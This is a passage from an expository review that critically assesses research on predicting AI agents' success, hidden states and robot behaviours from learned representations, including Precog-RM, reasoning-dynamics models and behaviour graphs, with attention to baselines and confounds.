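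Holding out one model at a time is also an easy test, since many of the 100 models have close relatives among the other 99. For example, the set includes three versions of the same Olmo model. Family resemblance can't fully explain the results, because using the average success rate of a model's family as the prediction gave a correlation of only 0.46 in ALFWorld. Leaving out whole families would show how well the method works for a model with no relatives in the set.

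Models with similar coordinates also acted alike in ALFWorld, where Fujikawa and colleagues compared the sequences of actions that models produced on the same tasks. A model's actions were more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the remaining models, by 0.88 standard deviations. The figure was 0.40 for the five models closest in size, 0.65 for the five with the closest success rates, and 0.60 when the nearest neighbours had to come from other model families. The similarity faded by about the thirtieth neighbour, and in the other environments the advantage over models with similar success rates mostly disappeared. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance variation between runs may have affected these figures.

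All these neighbours came from the original space, so the results do not show that a reader could find similar agents by looking at the t-SNE map. Repeating the predictions with neighbours chosen from the t-SNE positions would be an easy way to test this.

In one further experiment, Fujikawa and colleagues did use arrows to make a prediction, although they calculated them in the original space. A harness has optional components, such as a step where the model reasons in writing before acting. Adding one shifts the agent's coordinates by some vector. They added the vectors for two components to predict the coordinates of an agent with both, then measured that agent's actual coordinates.

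On customer-service tasks, the predicted and measured changes had a median cosine of 0.90. For one pair of components, replanning and written reasoning, the actual change was only 74 per cent as long as predicted. The median cosine was 0.81 on software problems and 0.63 in ALFWorld. These arrows have a firmer basis than the velocity arrows on cell maps, because both ends are measurements. But they predict an agent's coordinates, and readers would have to infer its behaviour from those.

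### Forecasting whether a run will succeed

An agent that attempts the same task many times may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested whether an agent's actions and observations reveal which attempts will succeed. The researchers used three language models and three sets of tasks: Tau2-Bench (customer service), BFCL and AgentClinic (diagnosing simulated patients). Each model attempted each task 50 times, and the researchers kept only the tasks with both successes and failures. A separate text-embedding model turned every action and observation into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

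They first trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs of a task and tested them on other runs of the same task. The best classifier had an area under the ROC curve between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Guessing would give 0.5.

A simple classifier needs many labelled runs of each new task. Gill and colleagues therefore trained a network, Precog-RM, to turn runs into shorter vectors in which successes and failures separate. On a new task, it takes a few labelled runs and averages the vectors of the successes and of the failures. If a new run is at distance d₊ from the average success and d₋ from the average failure, its predicted probability of success is

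e^(−d₊) / (e^(−d₊) + e^(−d₋)).

Distances of 1 and 2, for example, give a probability of 0.73.

On held-out tasks, with four labelled successes and four labelled failures, Precog-RM scored 0.92 on Tau2-Bench, 0.88 on BFCL and 0.78 on AgentClinic. The best simple classifiers given the same labelled runs scored 0.84, 0.81 and 0.73. The baselines are fair, and this is good evidence that the vectors predict outcomes. However, these scores are for complete runs, which makes the task closer to grading than to forecasting. Success on Tau2-Bench, for example, depends largely on the final state of a database, and the record of a complete run includes the agent's changes to that database.

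In AgentClinic, the leak would have been more direct, because the agent's last step names the diagnosis that determines success. Gill and colleagues removed that step from every run. They also evaluated only cases in which the agent did clearly worse when it could not order medical tests. In the other cases, the agent could often reach the diagnosis from general medical knowledge, so the outcome depended little on the record of the interview.

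To find out how predictable the diagnoses were, they repeated the final step ten times from each interview. For the three main models, all ten diagnoses received the same grade in only 40 to 61 per cent of runs. Even a forecast based on a perfect reading of the interview could therefore reach an area of only 0.89 to 0.95. For a fourth model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the grades matched in 95 per cent of runs, and the limit was 0.99. How well a run can be forecast therefore depends partly on how consistently the agent uses the information it has gathered.

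Partial runs provide a real test of forecasting. Gill and colleagues trained another version of Precog-RM on runs cut off at random points. It stopped a run as soon as its predicted probability of success or failure passed a threshold:

| | Tau2-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped early at a threshold of 0.9 | 45% | 37% |
| Correct predictions among those runs | 84% | 90% |
| Steps saved | 20% | 16% |
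| Correct predictions at a threshold of 0.8 | 74% | 77% |

The predictor was somewhat overconfident. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 90 per cent of its predictions would have been correct at the higher threshold and at least 80 per cent at the lower one. On AgentClinic, its early predictions were no better than chance.

The table also lacks a simple baseline, the accuracy of always guessing each task's more common outcome. That guess would be right 90 per cent of the time on some tasks, because the evaluation includes any task with at least five successes and five failures in 50 runs. Comparing the two would show how much of the accuracy comes from what happened in the run. Even so, the method goes further than the predictor in *Landscape of Thoughts*, which needed the complete chain of reasoning.

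Precog-RM ignores the order of the steps in a run, although Gill and colleagues describe a run as a path. When they added each step's position to the input in a preliminary study, the area under the curve fell from 0.91 to 0.81, and shuffling the steps in that version made almost no difference. The predictor relies on which states a run visited, so drawing a line through them would add nothing it uses. Order seemed to matter in one of the nine combinations of model and task set, where a classifier that used pairs of consecutive states scored 0.95 and Precog-RM scored 0.87.

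They also tested the forecasts while training an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task 16 times per round and learned from which attempts did better. Precog-RM stopped attempts early and used the predicted outcome as the reward. Ordinary training raised the success rate on test tasks from 20.8 to 35.0 per cent. A conservative setting used 10 per cent less computation and reached 35.6 per cent. A more aggressive setting used 47 per cent less and reached 31.9 per cent, or 78 per cent of the improvement from ordinary training. The most aggressive setting used 63 per cent less but achieved about half of that improvement.

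This is a demanding test because wrong forecasts affect later training and the model changes as it learns. The results show that the forecasts were useful, but three training runs per setting, with standard deviations of roughly 2 to 6 points, are too few to establish exactly how much using them reduced performance.

### Predicting hidden states

Researchers can also forecast a model's internal state. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the hidden states of eight language models at the end of each sentence of their reasoning. This gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They describe each step as the sum of drift, which depends on the current state, and random variation (diffusion).

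To make the calculation manageable, they used PCA to reduce the states to 40 dimensions, which hold about half the variance. A single linear rule, h_{t+1} ≈ Ah_t + c, accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the next state. Its errors fell into several groups, which Carson and Reisizadeh interpret as different phases of reasoning. Their full model therefore switches between four rules:

h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + noise.

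Here V contains the 40 principal components, z is the current phase, and M_z and b_z define the rule for that phase. On held-out trajectories, this model accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation.

That is a clear improvement over a single rule, but another important baseline is guessing that the state does not change. The formula starts from h_t, so some of its accuracy comes from consecutive states being alike. As a rough guide, suppose that every coordinate has the same correlation r with its value one sentence earlier, and that its variance stays constant. The best linear rule then explains r² of the variation, and guessing no change explains 2r − 1. If r² = 0.51, guessing no change would explain about 0.43 of the variation.

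Carson and Reisizadeh also removed the smallest steps from the data, which would make predicting no change look less accurate than it would on the complete trajectories.

The method also assumes that the directions PCA drops, which hold half of the variance, have little influence on the drift within the 40 it keeps. The share of variance cannot justify this assumption, as the example of the two systems at a fork showed, but repeating the forecasts with more dimensions would help to test it. The researchers plotted the four phases on two principal components of the errors, but did not use those plots in the forecasts.

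The model predicts one sentence ahead, and Carson and Reisizadeh did not train it to predict answers. Trajectories simulated with it reproduce general features of the real ones, such as step lengths and the time spent in each phase. This shows that the simulations are realistic on average, but not that the model can predict where a particular path goes.

*The Geometry of Thought* tries to predict further ahead, from the start of the reasoning to its end. A network takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, along with the change from that state to the next, and predicts the final hidden state. A separately trained decoder turns this prediction into the first token of the model's answer. On held-out legal classification problems, the decoder gave the right token 63.6 per cent of the time, 10 percentage points above the baselines.

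This result shows that the state at the start of the reasoning already contains information about the answer, but not that predicting the end state is useful. Everything the decoder receives comes from h₀ and h₁, so a decoder trained directly on those two vectors might do just as well.

*The Geometry of Thought* also claims that the shape of the representations determines how predictable the reasoning is. Its main example is law, where the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance falls from 501 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 274 in the 70-billion-parameter one, a change the paper calls crystallisation. But the 63.6 per cent comes from the smaller model, before any crystallisation, and the paper gives no result for the larger one. Linking shape to predictability would require predictions for several subjects and both models.

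The component counts are difficult to interpret. They describe only the states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. They also depend on the number of problems, since 164 programming problems can give at most 163 components. The value 501 appears for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one, so a limit in the calculation may have produced it.

Extending a path is a poor way to forecast these states because each step tends to partly reverse the one before. The average cosine between consecutive steps was about −0.4 in all four subjects and both models. *The Geometry of Thought* attributes this to the design of transformers. However, as with CODI's reversals, states in no particular order could give a similar value, so the pattern is not good evidence of an orderly process.

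### Decisions made from a picture

In all these studies, a program made the predictions. For *Behavior Graphs*, a study of robot arms that learn from human demonstrations, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to make decisions from a picture and then checked how those decisions turned out.

One method builds a graph of a robot's behaviours from the vectors by which its control network encodes what the robot observes at each moment. The method averages these vectors over short periods, reduces them with UMAP and groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each group becomes a node in the graph, representing one behaviour, such as grasping a bowl. Arrows between nodes show how often one behaviour followed another, and the last arrows lead to success or failure. Unlike a UMAP scatterplot, the graph can be read without interpreting distances on the page.

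The arrows can still be misleading. If half the runs go from A to B and succeed, and the other half go from C to B and fail, the graph gives success and failure equal chances after B. Multiplying the probabilities along the arrows then gives a 25 per cent chance of going from A through B to failure, though no run did so. Bauer and colleagues therefore also offer a tree, which keeps routes with different histories apart but has many more nodes.

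In the user study, eighteen people each looked at 60 runs of a robot task and chose which kind of demonstration to collect next to improve the robot. They used the graph for one task and videos for another, and could choose between the two for a third. For each kind of demonstration, the researchers had already added 30 examples, retrained the robot and measured its new success rate, so they knew how good each choice was.

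Sixteen of the 18 chose the graph for the third task. Participants rated the graph 40 per cent less demanding on their time than the videos and 38 per cent less effortful, although these are impressions rather than measured times. Their decisions were no better with the graph. The gap between the best available choice and theirs was 0.9 percentage points larger, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.1 points smaller to 8.5 points larger. In one of the three tasks, no kind of demonstration made a significant difference. The study supports the graph as a more convenient way to review runs, but it does not show that people predict better with it.

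Bauer and colleagues also used the graph to estimate how far a robot was through a task. If reaching for an object takes 30 per cent of a successful run on average and grasping it takes the next 20 per cent, a robot halfway through the grasp is at 40 per cent. Across 43 data sets, with separate runs for testing, the average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network that used the same vectors had an error of 0.155.

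The method must know when each behaviour ended to tell how far through it the robot was, so this is not a forecast. True progress in this test is the share of the run that has elapsed, so anyone with the complete recording could score perfectly by dividing the step number by the total. The graph's final progress estimate separated successes from failures no better than the neural network's. Both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, while a specialised vision-language model reached 0.82.

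The most readable picture need not come from the most accurate grouping. Bauer and colleagues compared reduction methods by testing how well the resulting groups matched stages of the robot's task, using a score from 0 to 1. With the control network's vectors, the score was 0.26 without any reduction, 0.25 with PCA and 0.16 with UMAP. They still chose UMAP, because it gave the most readable graphs with these vectors and more consistent scores overall. The lower score does not prove that UMAP is worse, because the scores varied a lot between the three data sets and UMAP did best with two other kinds of vector.

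### When conditions change

A simplified representation that works well on familiar cases can fail on new ones. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues used dimensionality reduction and clustering to simplify the representations inside trained transformers. The simplified versions matched the original networks closely on familiar kinds of input, but less closely on inputs that tested generalisation.

PCA can cause such a failure by dropping a coordinate that hardly varies in familiar cases. Suppose the coordinate stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in all of those cases, but a new kind of input raises it to 5. The reduced vector will not show the change, even if it alters what the network does next. Testing on held-out cases of the familiar kind would not reveal the problem, because the coordinate hardly varies in those either.

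Precog-RM failed in a similar way when Gill and colleagues trained it on one set of tasks and tested it on another. The table shows its area under the ROC curve, along with the scores of the same network with random, untrained weights:

| Training data | Tau2-Bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| BFCL | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| AgentClinic | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
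| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

On an unfamiliar set of tasks, the trained network always did worse than the untrained one, because training had made it insensitive to differences that mattered on other tasks. It did much better with unfamiliar language models on familiar kinds of task. The average area there was 0.80 after training on one other model and 0.84 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included the model being tested.

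Differences in difficulty can also make a prediction fail or even point the wrong way. Suppose that agents attempt an easy task and a hard one, and that each run is either short or long:

| | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard task | 1 of 10 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Both tasks | 73 of 100 (73%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

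When the two tasks are combined, long runs fail more often because most of them are attempts at the hard task, even though long runs succeed more often within each task. A predictor trained on the combined runs could therefore learn to treat length as a sign of failure, and using it to stop long runs early would remove the runs more likely to succeed at each task. A map could have the same problem if position partly reflects run length. Gill and colleagues avoid it by comparing each run only with others from the same task.
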